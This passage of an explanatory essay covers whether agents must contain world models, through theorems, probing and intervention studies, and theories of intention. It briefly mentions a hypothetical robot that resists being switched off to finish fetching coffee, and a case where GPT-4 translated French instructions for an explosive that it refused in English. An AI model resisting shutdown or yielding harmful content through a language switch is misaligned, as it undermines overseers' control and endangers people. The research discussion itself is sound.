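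Each attempt adds two steps to the goal (reach the door and push it, then get the specified result) and the first turn adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. The theorem guarantees that the error in the estimate is no larger than:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability. The bound gives these values:

| P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
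| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

Even a very incompetent agent can reveal a good model if its goals are long enough. One that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy would reveal P to within about 0.07 at a depth of 1,001. The last row shows a weakness, because the possible error is larger than P itself. An event that happens once in a hundred tries will most likely not happen at all in 50 attempts, so even a perfect agent would answer all of these bets as if the event were impossible. An agent can therefore succeed at goals of a given depth without knowing about rare results, however damaging they are.

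### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is useless for goals of depth 1, and a second theorem in the same paper shows that a better proof could not fix this. Even if an agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve at the very next step, nobody can work out any limit on any transition probability from its choices.

The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, whether a given result has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Someone who sees only the policy can't rule out that the agent lives in such a world.

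This is why it is reasonable to say that agents concerned only with immediate outcomes need no world model. But their choices still contain some information about the environment. If such an agent is perfect at these goals and pushes a door rather than pulling it when asked to open it, then pushing works at least as often as pulling. The outsider can't learn how often either works. For each immediate goal, the agent has a correct ranking of its actions, like the ranking given by the value robot's two numbers, but without the numbers themselves.

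### An experiment with a model already inside

The DeepMind researchers tested the method in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They then used a simplified version of the procedure to query the agents about goals of up to 600 steps.

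The average error fell as the agents gained experience. At a depth of 50, it was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. Longer goals reduced the error more for the experienced agents. Increasing the depth from 10 to 600 lowered their error from 0.066 to 0.031, but lowered the least experienced agents' error only from 0.171 to 0.155. The inexperienced agents' error probably stayed high because the method was by then accurately recovering their beliefs, which were wrong.

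All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful about them, but the method still recovered good models. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method on real systems, since few of those will succeed at every goal of a given depth.

The experiment used model-based agents, so it doesn't show that agents without a built-in model come to have one. Its agents estimated the transition probabilities from their experience and used those estimates to calculate their answer to each bet. The method was meant to recover the same estimates without having access to them.

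### Changed surroundings, chance and hidden states

The theorem concerns new goals in a world that stays the same. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved a similar result about a changing world: an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model of those surroundings. *General agents contain world models* compares the two results and concludes that adapting to new surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals.

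Suppose a building's smoke alarm and sprinkler always come on in the same time step. A robot can plan from a table of which states follow which actions, and the table will list "alarm on, sprinkler on" as a single result. The table doesn't show whether the alarm sets off the sprinkler or the sprinkler sets off the alarm. While the building stays the same, the robot doesn't need to know this to achieve any goal. But if someone disconnects the alarm, the robot needs to know it to predict whether the sprinkler will still work. A world model that is complete enough for every goal in the current building can therefore fail to predict what happens after the building changes.

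*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's other restrictions. The original theorem covers only agents that always do the same thing in the same circumstances. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a fair coin on every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. It would still qualify, because winning half the time is at least half of the best possible result.

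He also shows that the bets can be much simpler. The original bets cover every order in which the door might open at most *k* times out of ten. In the simpler version, the agent chooses between betting that the door will open on each of the next *r* pushes and betting that it will fail to open on each of the next *m*. For a door that opens 30 per cent of the time, the probability of one opening is 0.3, of three failures in a row 0.34, and of four in a row 0.24. A perfect agent will therefore choose three failures over one opening, but one opening over four failures. An outsider who sees those two choices can work out that the door's true probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With more such bets, the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

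The other extension, which is more surprising, covers agents that can't see which state they are in, even if all states look exactly alike. In a finite world with no dead ends, such a robot could wander at random and eventually push the door as many times as the goal required. Without a deadline, wandering is as good as any other method. The robot only has to get the first turn right, and for that it needs to know which side of the bet is more likely to win.

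The theorem describes goals in terms of what actually happens, but the robot has only its observations. Cifuentes draws the odd consequence that "the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it". If the goals were about observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the door. He adds that penalizing slowness might also make the result false.

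This case shows how much the theorem's first assumption matters. A robot that never sees whether the door opens cannot learn how often it does. If the robot still wins its bets, the information must have come from somewhere else, such as its designer. The policy then contains the information, as the theorem implies, but the robot did nothing to acquire it.

### Beliefs fitted to choices

Working out beliefs from bets is an old idea. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, she chooses as if maximising expected utility, with one particular set of probabilities. Such results are called representation theorems. Suppose someone would rather win £10 if it rains tomorrow than if a die shows 1 or 2, but would rather win it if the die shows 1, 2 or 3 than if it rains. Her probability for rain is then between a third and a half.

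She would get the same number if she lived in a desert and had never looked at a forecast. Savage's axioms require her choices to be consistent, but her probabilities can still be wrong. *General agents contain world models* gives the more extreme example of a policy that picks every action at random. Some probabilities and utilities may make this policy optimal (equal utilities for all outcomes would do), but an agent doesn't need to learn a model to act at random.

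The newer theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, not that its preferences are consistent, so the probabilities it recovers are close to the true ones. This is an advance on the question of whether a capable agent must have learned something about the world. It also explains why the theorem needs goals of more than one step, while representation theorems typically deal with single choices.

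One can also combine the two approaches. Suppose the agent does nearly as well as possible, as judged by its own model of the world. The same procedure then recovers that model, including any errors. But this version assumes from the start that the agent has a model, so it can't help prove that the agent must have one.

### From information to anticipation

*General agents need world models*, a conference poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues about the same theorems, sums up the result as "Agents = World models" and adds that there is no model-free path to artificial general intelligence. That is true in the sense that any policy with this range of abilities must contain the information, however it was trained. It doesn't follow that the designers have to build in a predictor, or that the agent will use one. The full paper is more careful, saying that the theorem proves neither that the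 agent plans with the model nor anything deeper about what the agent knows.

A lookup table shows why that caution is necessary. A world of 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With ten attempts per bet and ten values of k, that makes 20,000 bets. A table could list the best first action for each bet, plus at most 400 directions for getting from one state to another. An agent that followed this table would make the best choice in every bet the proof uses, and the procedure would recover all 2,000 probabilities from its choices. But the agent would only look up one entry at a time. It would be like a betting shop clerk who works from a list of which bets to accept and might never have thought about the probabilities an economist could work out from it.

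Model-free learning could even produce the table. An agent could try both sides of each bet thousands of times and keep the side that won more often, just as the value robot averaged its trips. The agent would then contain the information in the theorem's sense, but that information would be spread across entries the agent couldn't combine.

Limited memory seems a good reason to expect that very general agents do anticipate, although the theorem doesn't assume any memory limit. As stated, the theorem requires success at all goals up to depth n, and Cifuentes calculates that their number grows doubly exponentially with depth. A table covering all of them would be too big for any agent of realistic size. Such an agent would have to work out its answers from something more compact, and a set of transition probabilities is an excellent candidate. But this argument gets weaker as the number of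 goals shrinks, and the proof uses only a small fraction of them.

The inference can also fail in the other direction, because an agent with an accurate model might plan badly and fail at many goals. The procedure may then underestimate what the agent knows. The overtrained rats, which still knew what the lever produced, show that an agent's performance may not reflect its knowledge.

The theorem establishes that a general enough agent contains a world model, if "world model" means only information from which someone could predict what will follow. Premise 2 also requires the agent itself to link acts to outcomes before it acts. One could test whether an agent does this by giving it a single new fact, like the news of the cabinet in corridor A. If told that the door now opens 60 per cent of the time, an agent that predicts could revise all its bets on the door at once, while the agent with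 the table couldn't tell which entries to correct. Experiments on the internal activity of trained networks are needed to find out which of these agents they resemble.

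## Do networks trained without a model learn to anticipate consequences?

Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it predicts outcomes or only looks up stored answers. A network turns an observation into an action through layers of arithmetic, which produce intermediate numbers called activations.

Premise 2 of the central argument requires the agent's activations to predict future states as well as represent the present one. Changing a prediction should also change what the agent does.

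### Reading activations and changing them

To probe a network, researchers record its activations in many situations and label each situation with the quantity they are looking for. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which scores each possible label by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding the results. If the probe predicts well in new situations, the activations contain information about that quantity.

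Even if a network's activations contain this information, the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also intervene by altering the activations and observing how the behaviour changes. Li and colleagues recount that the researchers who discovered a neuron that tracks the sentiment of Amazon reviews fixed its value at zero or one while the network was writing, and this affected the sentiment of the text.

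*Emergent World Representations* (2022), which made the combination of probing and intervention well known, studied a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes could tell from the activations which squares were black, white or empty. When the researchers edited the activations until the probe reported a change to a single square, the network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites this as evidence that such representations have causal powers, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor required of genuine representations. The network represents the present board and uses that representation, but the experiment didn't test whether it also predicts how the board will look after a move.

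### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is a better test of prediction. The player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a model-free agent called DRC that behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved more levels when they made it wait before its first move.

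In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plans themselves. For every square of the grid, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The first prediction covers only the agent's own movements, while the second also covers what will happen to the boxes, so it is closer to what a world model provides.

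Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for each square, so a probe with five possible labels (four directions and "never") needed only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, so the network must have computed much of the prediction itself.

When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the agent seemed to abandon a route that turned out to be blocked. Forcing the agent to stand still for five steps made the routes more accurate. The researchers also give examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, which never happens in ordinary Sokoban. This resembles the test of the cabinet in corridor A, although a few examples aren't enough to establish how reliably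 the agent adapts.

To test whether the agent used its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added its direction for the first step of the long route to the activations for the appropriate square. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

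| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe edit | Agent's own route: random edit | Box's route: probe edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits may sometimes succeed because anything that disrupts the short route can send the agent the other way, but the gap is still large. The plans also became readable at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra computation time.

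### Predictions with little effect

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. A probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of moves 50 steps ahead. The paper also compares how well each probe predicted with how often an edit based on it changed the agent's action as intended. The prediction column gives F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a probe finds with the share of its answers that are right (100 is perfect). The last column counts an edit as a success if any of the alternative directions worked.

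| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Average effect of edits | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will go | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Where the agent will go | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but edits based on it have almost no effect. From probing alone, the researchers would have credited the agent with four kinds of plan, but they found good causal evidence for only one.

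They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. It seems to have learned to do this to give itself more time to plan. Its plans improve faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and making it wait for six steps at the start removes about three quarters of the early circles.

### How the network builds a route

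Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the network's plan without probes. Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares. In 59 of the 96 channels, a high value on a square roughly means that the box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. When the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

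The researchers then traced the weights that connect the channels. Suppose a box has a clear square to its right and a wall beyond that. First, weights that respond to the box raise the "right" value on its square. Other weights then copy that value one square to the right, where the push would take the box. The wall contributes a negative value, which stops the route and spreads back along it until the route disappears. If two routes remain, their values suppress each other until only the stronger one is left. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in one level, both routes stayed active.

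These weights form part of a transition model, because they encode how each action changes a position and which moves are impossible. The agent learned this in training, which is the best evidence here that model-free training can produce the links that premise 2 requires. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10 × 10 grids to solve a 40 × 40 level.

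It is less clear whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues thought it strongly resembled a search in both directions. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, because it found no representation of such values. The 2025 study largely reconciles these two views. It found that routes compete and that shorter ones tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner, but the network doesn't seem to calculate how long each route is. The agent therefore anticipates where pushes lead, but it compares the results only crudely.

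Sokoban may also be an unusually favourable case. Short-sighted moves can lead to failure in the game, and DRC's design gives each square of the grid its own place in the network. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Reflexes in a survival game

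A 2025 experiment gives some reason to doubt that networks trained without a model learn to anticipate consequences. It used Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which a player has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. Researchers trained a model-free agent with about 5 million weights on a billion steps of the game, hoping to find long-range reasoning that they could redirect towards goals they chose.

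Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals accurately, but so did probes given only the raw observation. The player's surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious, so the probes' accuracy was not evidence that the agent represented a goal. Adding the probes' directions to the activations also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

The researchers had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the agent further on a different reward, such as one for hunting cows, and then transplanted the changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy at the new task. They concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which one can partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that one could direct at any goal. The transplant may just have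 strengthened a habit such as "if there is a cow nearby, attack it".

This fits the value robot better than the prediction robot. But the probes tested for goals, not predictions of the consequences of actions, and could detect only information stored linearly. The agent might predict the next few steps well enough without having a goal that anyone could replace with another.

### A language model's map of a grid

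Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid worlds, and tested whether it holds a map of the grid. At each step the model receives the whole grid as text, reasons in words and then chooses a move. They trained two probes to predict, from the model's activations before it began to reason, whether a given cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network, which can also pick up non-linear patterns. They then took the most likely positions of the agent and the goal from the map that the probes decoded, and checked whether the model's moves were optimal on that map. Their conference poster gives the probe accuracies by grid size.

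| Grid size | Neural probe accuracy | Linear probe accuracy | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 72.4 | 20.3 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 69.4 | 28.7 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 × 11 | 74.7 | 31.6 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 × 13 | 70.7 | 27.6 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 69.0 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

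On the smallest grids, the linear probe did about as well as picking one of the five labels at random. The neural probe recovered a blurry map, tending to mark several cells around the true position of the agent or the goal and placing walls less reliably.

On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistakes would have been correct moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of its failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but the figure probably overstates how many. On an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to a given square, so many mistakes would be correct by chance even on a wrong map. The share of mistakes that would be correct on the decoded map is highest (88 per cent) on fairly open grids and lowest (37 per cent) in mazes, where such chance matches are least likely. The real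 grid also accounts for the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every size.

The model also favoured a useless key when it had two equally short routes and one of them had a key on it, picking up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without a key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. If so, a learned association can interfere with pursuing the stated goal even in a model that has a map.

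The probes decoded the map with 75 per cent accuracy before the model reasoned and 60 per cent afterwards. The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Its accuracy for the first move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent after reasoning, but sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode beforehand. Before reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because paths through a grid often continue in a straight line.

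The most important test was inconclusive. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid, which is much like showing it a different grid, or just before it gives its answer, which is much like copying out another run's answer. So there is decent evidence that GPT-OSS-20B represents the present state and some evidence that it predicts its next few moves, but little that the decoded plan guides those moves.

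### Words chosen in advance

A language model's outputs become part of its later input, so it might also plan its own text. Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before writing the second line. Altering that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

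Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans a future word only if it has a representation that causes it both to produce that word later and to prepare a suitable context for it. Being able to decode the word in advance is not enough, because a probe could also predict the future outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" because "accountant" is coming. In the Qwen-3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an", while the smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the features that represented the planned word made the larger models worse at choosing "an". In couplets, however, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

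*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows particularly clearly that a language model can contain information about a coming rhyme without using it to choose the rhyme. The study tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the other models, because they continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

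How far ahead a model plans also seems to depend on the task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that models reasoning step by step may represent the answer vaguely early on, but without a precise plan for reaching it. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that information about future outputs drops sharply with distance. On path-finding problems, by contrast, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds information that lasts over longer distances, including some about correct paths the model did not take.

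Planning seems to increase with model size, so results from these models may not hold for larger ones. The results also concern a narrow kind of anticipation. When a model plans a rhyme, it predicts its own output, and when it chooses "an" so that it can write "accountant" next, it fits means to an end in a small way. Neither requires predicting how something outside the model would respond.

### Does the probe supply the plan?

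A powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle itself, using activations that contain only a copy of the board. The best safeguard is to compare it with a probe on the raw input. Probes on the activations did much better than that in Sokoban, but no better in Craftax. Arghal and colleagues instead varied the size of their plan decoder. If the decoder had been working out the route itself, larger versions should have done better, but a decoder with two layers beat one with four. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison with the raw input, since a larger decoder can also do worse because it is harder to train.

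In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) had Gemma-4-31B choose between two paths described by rules in its prompt, and tried to decode a state on the path it rejected. The probe had to pick the correct state from six candidates in both versions of a paired puzzle. It did so in 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs, no better than guessing, while a simple predictor that used features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5 per cent.

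In follow-up work, Sion noticed that a decoder could find the rejected state by identifying the state on the chosen path and ruling it out. Its success would therefore not show that the model had represented the alternative. Once he redesigned the puzzles to prevent this shortcut, accuracy was 52.1 per cent where guessing would give 50, a difference that could easily be chance. He does not conclude that the model fails to represent the alternatives, because a different probe might find them.

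Probes can also make a network look less capable than it is. Edits based on the 2024 Sokoban probe for the agent's movements had a best-case effect of 20.7 per cent. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the relevant channels directly, the figure rose to 53.2 per cent. The probe-based edits were less effective because the probe had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

### Could the intervention have failed?

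Intervention experiments could be accused of circularity, because researchers who say that an edit "changes the plan" identified the plan with their own probe. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) analyses the general problem by distinguishing an action in the world, such as altering some activations, from an intervention in a researcher's model, such as setting "planned route" to "long". If researchers use that model to decide which intervention an action counts as, they risk making the model impossible to refute, because they could always say that an edit without the expected effect "hadn't really changed the plan". The paper shows that several appealing requirements for matching actions to interventions lead to this circularity when combined, and it describes five ways to avoid it and make predictions that can fail.

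The charge mostly doesn't apply to the Sokoban experiments. The researchers chose their edits by a fixed rule and judged them by the route the agent took, not by the probe's output afterwards. Many edits failed, including most of those based on the probes for the next box and the next target. The Othello experiment used its probe to decide when an edit was complete, but the rules of Othello determined which moves should follow.

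A successful edit can still mislead if it damages something else. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires an edit to produce the whole intended sequence of events, and requires that random and wrongly aimed edits fail to do so. The long routes in Bush and colleagues' levels come close to this standard, although the researchers repeated part of the edit at every step. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped inserting a bad plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. This suggests that the agent keeps checking its plan against the board rather than merely carrying out a stored list of moves.

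## Can an agent know how to reach a goal but not its side effects?

The Sokoban agents predict where boxes will go because they can't solve the levels otherwise. If a designer put a vase on the grid that affected neither the rules nor the reward, training would give an agent no reason to predict when the vase would break. The agent could then know how to solve every level without knowing whether its moves would break the vase.

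To reach a goal, an agent needs to track only what affects success. Suppose 50 things in the water-carrying robot's building can each be in one of two conditions, such as a window open or shut, and a delivery depends on three of them. The robot can plan deliveries perfectly by considering the 2³ = 8 combinations of those three. But a trip might change any of the other 47, which have 2⁴⁷ combinations, about 140 trillion. It might also change things nobody thought to include in the 50.

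In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compare a designer's difficulty in listing every side effect an agent should avoid with the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged.

An agent sometimes has to learn about side effects to reach its goal. If shards of vase punctured the robot's tyres, it would have to learn about the vase to deliver water. An agent with many goals also has to know more about its environment, because a side effect of pursuing one goal can mean failing at another. A robot with the goal "deliver the water and spare the vase" fails if the vase breaks. But the theorem of Richens and colleagues can't guarantee that such a robot knows what breaks the vase, because it doesn't cover irreversible damage, which is often the kind that matters most.

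### Ignorance, indifference and disregard

An agent that causes harm as a side effect may be unable to predict the harm, may predict it and give it no weight, or may have good evidence of it and disregard that evidence. The robot could break the vase in any of these ways:

| Condition | What happens in the robot | What would make it spare the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Its table of outcomes doesn't mention the vase | Information about the vase, and a penalty for breaking it |
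| Indifference | Its table lists the broken vase, but the reward gives the vase no weight | A penalty |
| Disregard | There is a penalty and the camera shows the vase, but the robot treats the image as a reflection and plans as if the corridor were empty | A change in how it handles evidence |

A robot might break a vase because it can't predict the breakage, or because it predicts the breakage but gives it no weight. The result looks the same to an onlooker, but the two problems need different fixes. A penalty for breaking the vase won't be enough if the robot can't predict when that will happen. If it can already predict the breakage but doesn't count it as a reason to act differently, giving it more information won't help.

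### Two bombers

Philosophers have mostly discussed agents who foresee the harm. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. On her account, if he knows about the poison but is only doing his usual job for his usual pay, he intentionally fills the house's tank but doesn't intentionally fill it with poisoned water, because the poison is no part of his answer to why he is pumping.

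Michael Bratman sharpened the contrast in 1987 with two bombers. Terror Bomber plans to kill schoolchildren to demoralise the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the same deaths, but only Terror Bomber intends them. Bratman explained the difference by the role intentions play in planning. Unlike Strategic Bomber, Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, can't also order a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the school, and has to aim at the children's new location if they move.

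Bratman's marks of intention suit machines well because they concern what an agent would do if something changed, not how it feels about the deaths. But they assume that the agent plans. The value robot never works out how to do anything, so nothing in it could function as either bomber's intention does.

Criminal law can also count the side effects of Strategic Bomber's attack as intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) explains that direct intent requires a person to have desired the outcome. Indirect (or oblique) intent also covers the almost certain side effects of what they directly intended. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the people on board. Indirect intent depends on foresight, so a machine that can't predict the side effects of its actions could not have it, however much damage it did.

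### Does weighing a side effect mean deciding on it?

Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* (2022) adapts Anscombe's case. A billionaire offers Ben $3 million to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben starts pumping, discovers a family inside, and reluctantly carries on. Most people would deny that he intends to kill the family. But he thought about their deaths and chose to continue, so it seems evasive to say that he decided only to pump gas.

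Rozeboom (2015) argues in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* that a rational agent who weighs a side effect does decide on it. His example is a father who can't both collect his child from school and get to a job interview. If the father decides to go to the interview but treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts, he hasn't settled the question he was deliberating about. Rozeboom adds that believing a decision has a cost can't be the same as accepting that cost, because people often reopen a decision when they come to believe it has a serious cost.

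Others think belief is enough. Gilbert Harman held that including side effects in decisions wastes mental effort, since we can keep track of them in our beliefs. Stewart Goetz held that a decision includes only the features that count in favour of the action. Rozeboom replies that both overlook that a decision is meant to end deliberation, which also covers the action's drawbacks.

He doesn't conclude that the father intends to leave his child at school, because a decision settles a question while an intention guides later planning, and the father won't look for ways to keep the child waiting. Peet avoids separating decision from intention by treating intention as comparative. For Peet, Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live, because he would leave them unharmed if he could still pump the gas.

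Peet's comparison accurately describes a planner with a small penalty. If the prediction robot's penalty for breaking the vase is 0.1, corridor A is still worth about 0.72, more than corridor B's 0.66. The robot breaks the vase rather than take the longer corridor, but it would take an equally short route around the vase if there were one, while an indifferent robot might not. So the dissenters are right that weighing a side effect differs from merely foreseeing it. It is less clear that we need to call the result an intention, since the robot still does nothing to make sure that the vase breaks.

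### The burning garage

Ward and colleagues turn the distinction into a definition that one can apply to machines. In its first version, an agent intends to cause an outcome *o* with an action *a* if guaranteeing that another action *a′* would also cause *o* would make *a′* just as good for the agent:

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

Here U is the value to the agent. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the payout at 10, the trouble of lighting the fire at −1, and the loss of Alice's car at −2.

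| What Bob does | What someone guarantees | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Lights the fire | Nothing | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |
| Leaves the garage alone | Nothing | 0 |
| Leaves the garage alone | The payout | 10 |
| Leaves the garage alone | The garage burns anyway | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Leaves the garage alone | The destruction of Alice's car | −2 |

If the payout were guaranteed, Bob would do better by not burning the garage (10 against 7), so he intends to get the payout. He also intends the garage to burn, because that is how he gets the payout. But guaranteeing that the car is destroyed would give him no reason not to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. The definition therefore covers direct intent but not oblique intent.

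It also counts every necessary step of a plan as intended. If a robot resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee, it intends to stay on, because it would not resist if it were guaranteed to stay on.

The first version fails when an agent has several reasons and none of them is enough alone. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax bill. Each benefit is worth 3 to her and the gift costs 4, so giving is worth 9 − 4 = 5. If she could have one benefit without giving, not giving would be worth only 3. She would still give, so the first version implies that she intends none of the benefits. The second version therefore allows a set of outcomes to be enough together, as long as no smaller set within it is enough. Any two of the benefits without giving would be worth 6, which is more than 5, and each benefit belongs to such a pair, so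 she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't want, because none of these sets needs it.

The final version deals with luck. Suppose a spy sends an enemy submarine a signal to lure it into a minefield. If the signal doesn't arrive but the submarine happens to sail into the minefield anyway, the spy got what he wanted but didn't intentionally cause it. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the test to outcomes in particular circumstances, and require that the set of circumstances, too, be no larger than necessary.

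### Reading intention from behaviour

All of this depends on what the agent believes about the world. A machine's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of intention. An observer fixes an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome.

They prove that the two versions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises its expected utility after every possible intervention, and it must depart from its alternative policy only for a strict gain. The second condition deals with ties. Suppose Bob didn't mind lighting the fire and didn't care about the car. If the payout were guaranteed, he would be indifferent between burning the garage and leaving it. He might burn it anyway, and an observer would wrongly conclude that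 he hadn't been after the money.

Robust optimality is the demanding condition. Richens and Everitt's theorem about adaptation, which Ward and colleagues cite in support of their own result, implies that requiring robust optimality comes very close to assuming the agent has a model. The value robot doesn't meet this condition. If someone else has already put a glass of water on the desk, it still sets off down corridor A. It might learn to stay put with enough retraining, but then the training process would have done the adapting, not the robot.

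Without robust optimality, the behavioural test is easy to pass. If a second heater keeps the room at 20 degrees, a thermostat leaves its own heater off, so by this test it intended the room to be at 20 degrees. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural version may attribute intent to a very broad range of systems. The test therefore can't show that an agent can have intentions without a model. Any agent whose real intentions it detects already has a model, and a system that passes without one may only be responding to feedback.

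The test also does not reliably distinguish ignorance from indifference. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they named the explosive and added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the changed response means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until it saw the explosive named in English, or that it may have recognised this all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned the explosive.

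### Penalties for closing off options

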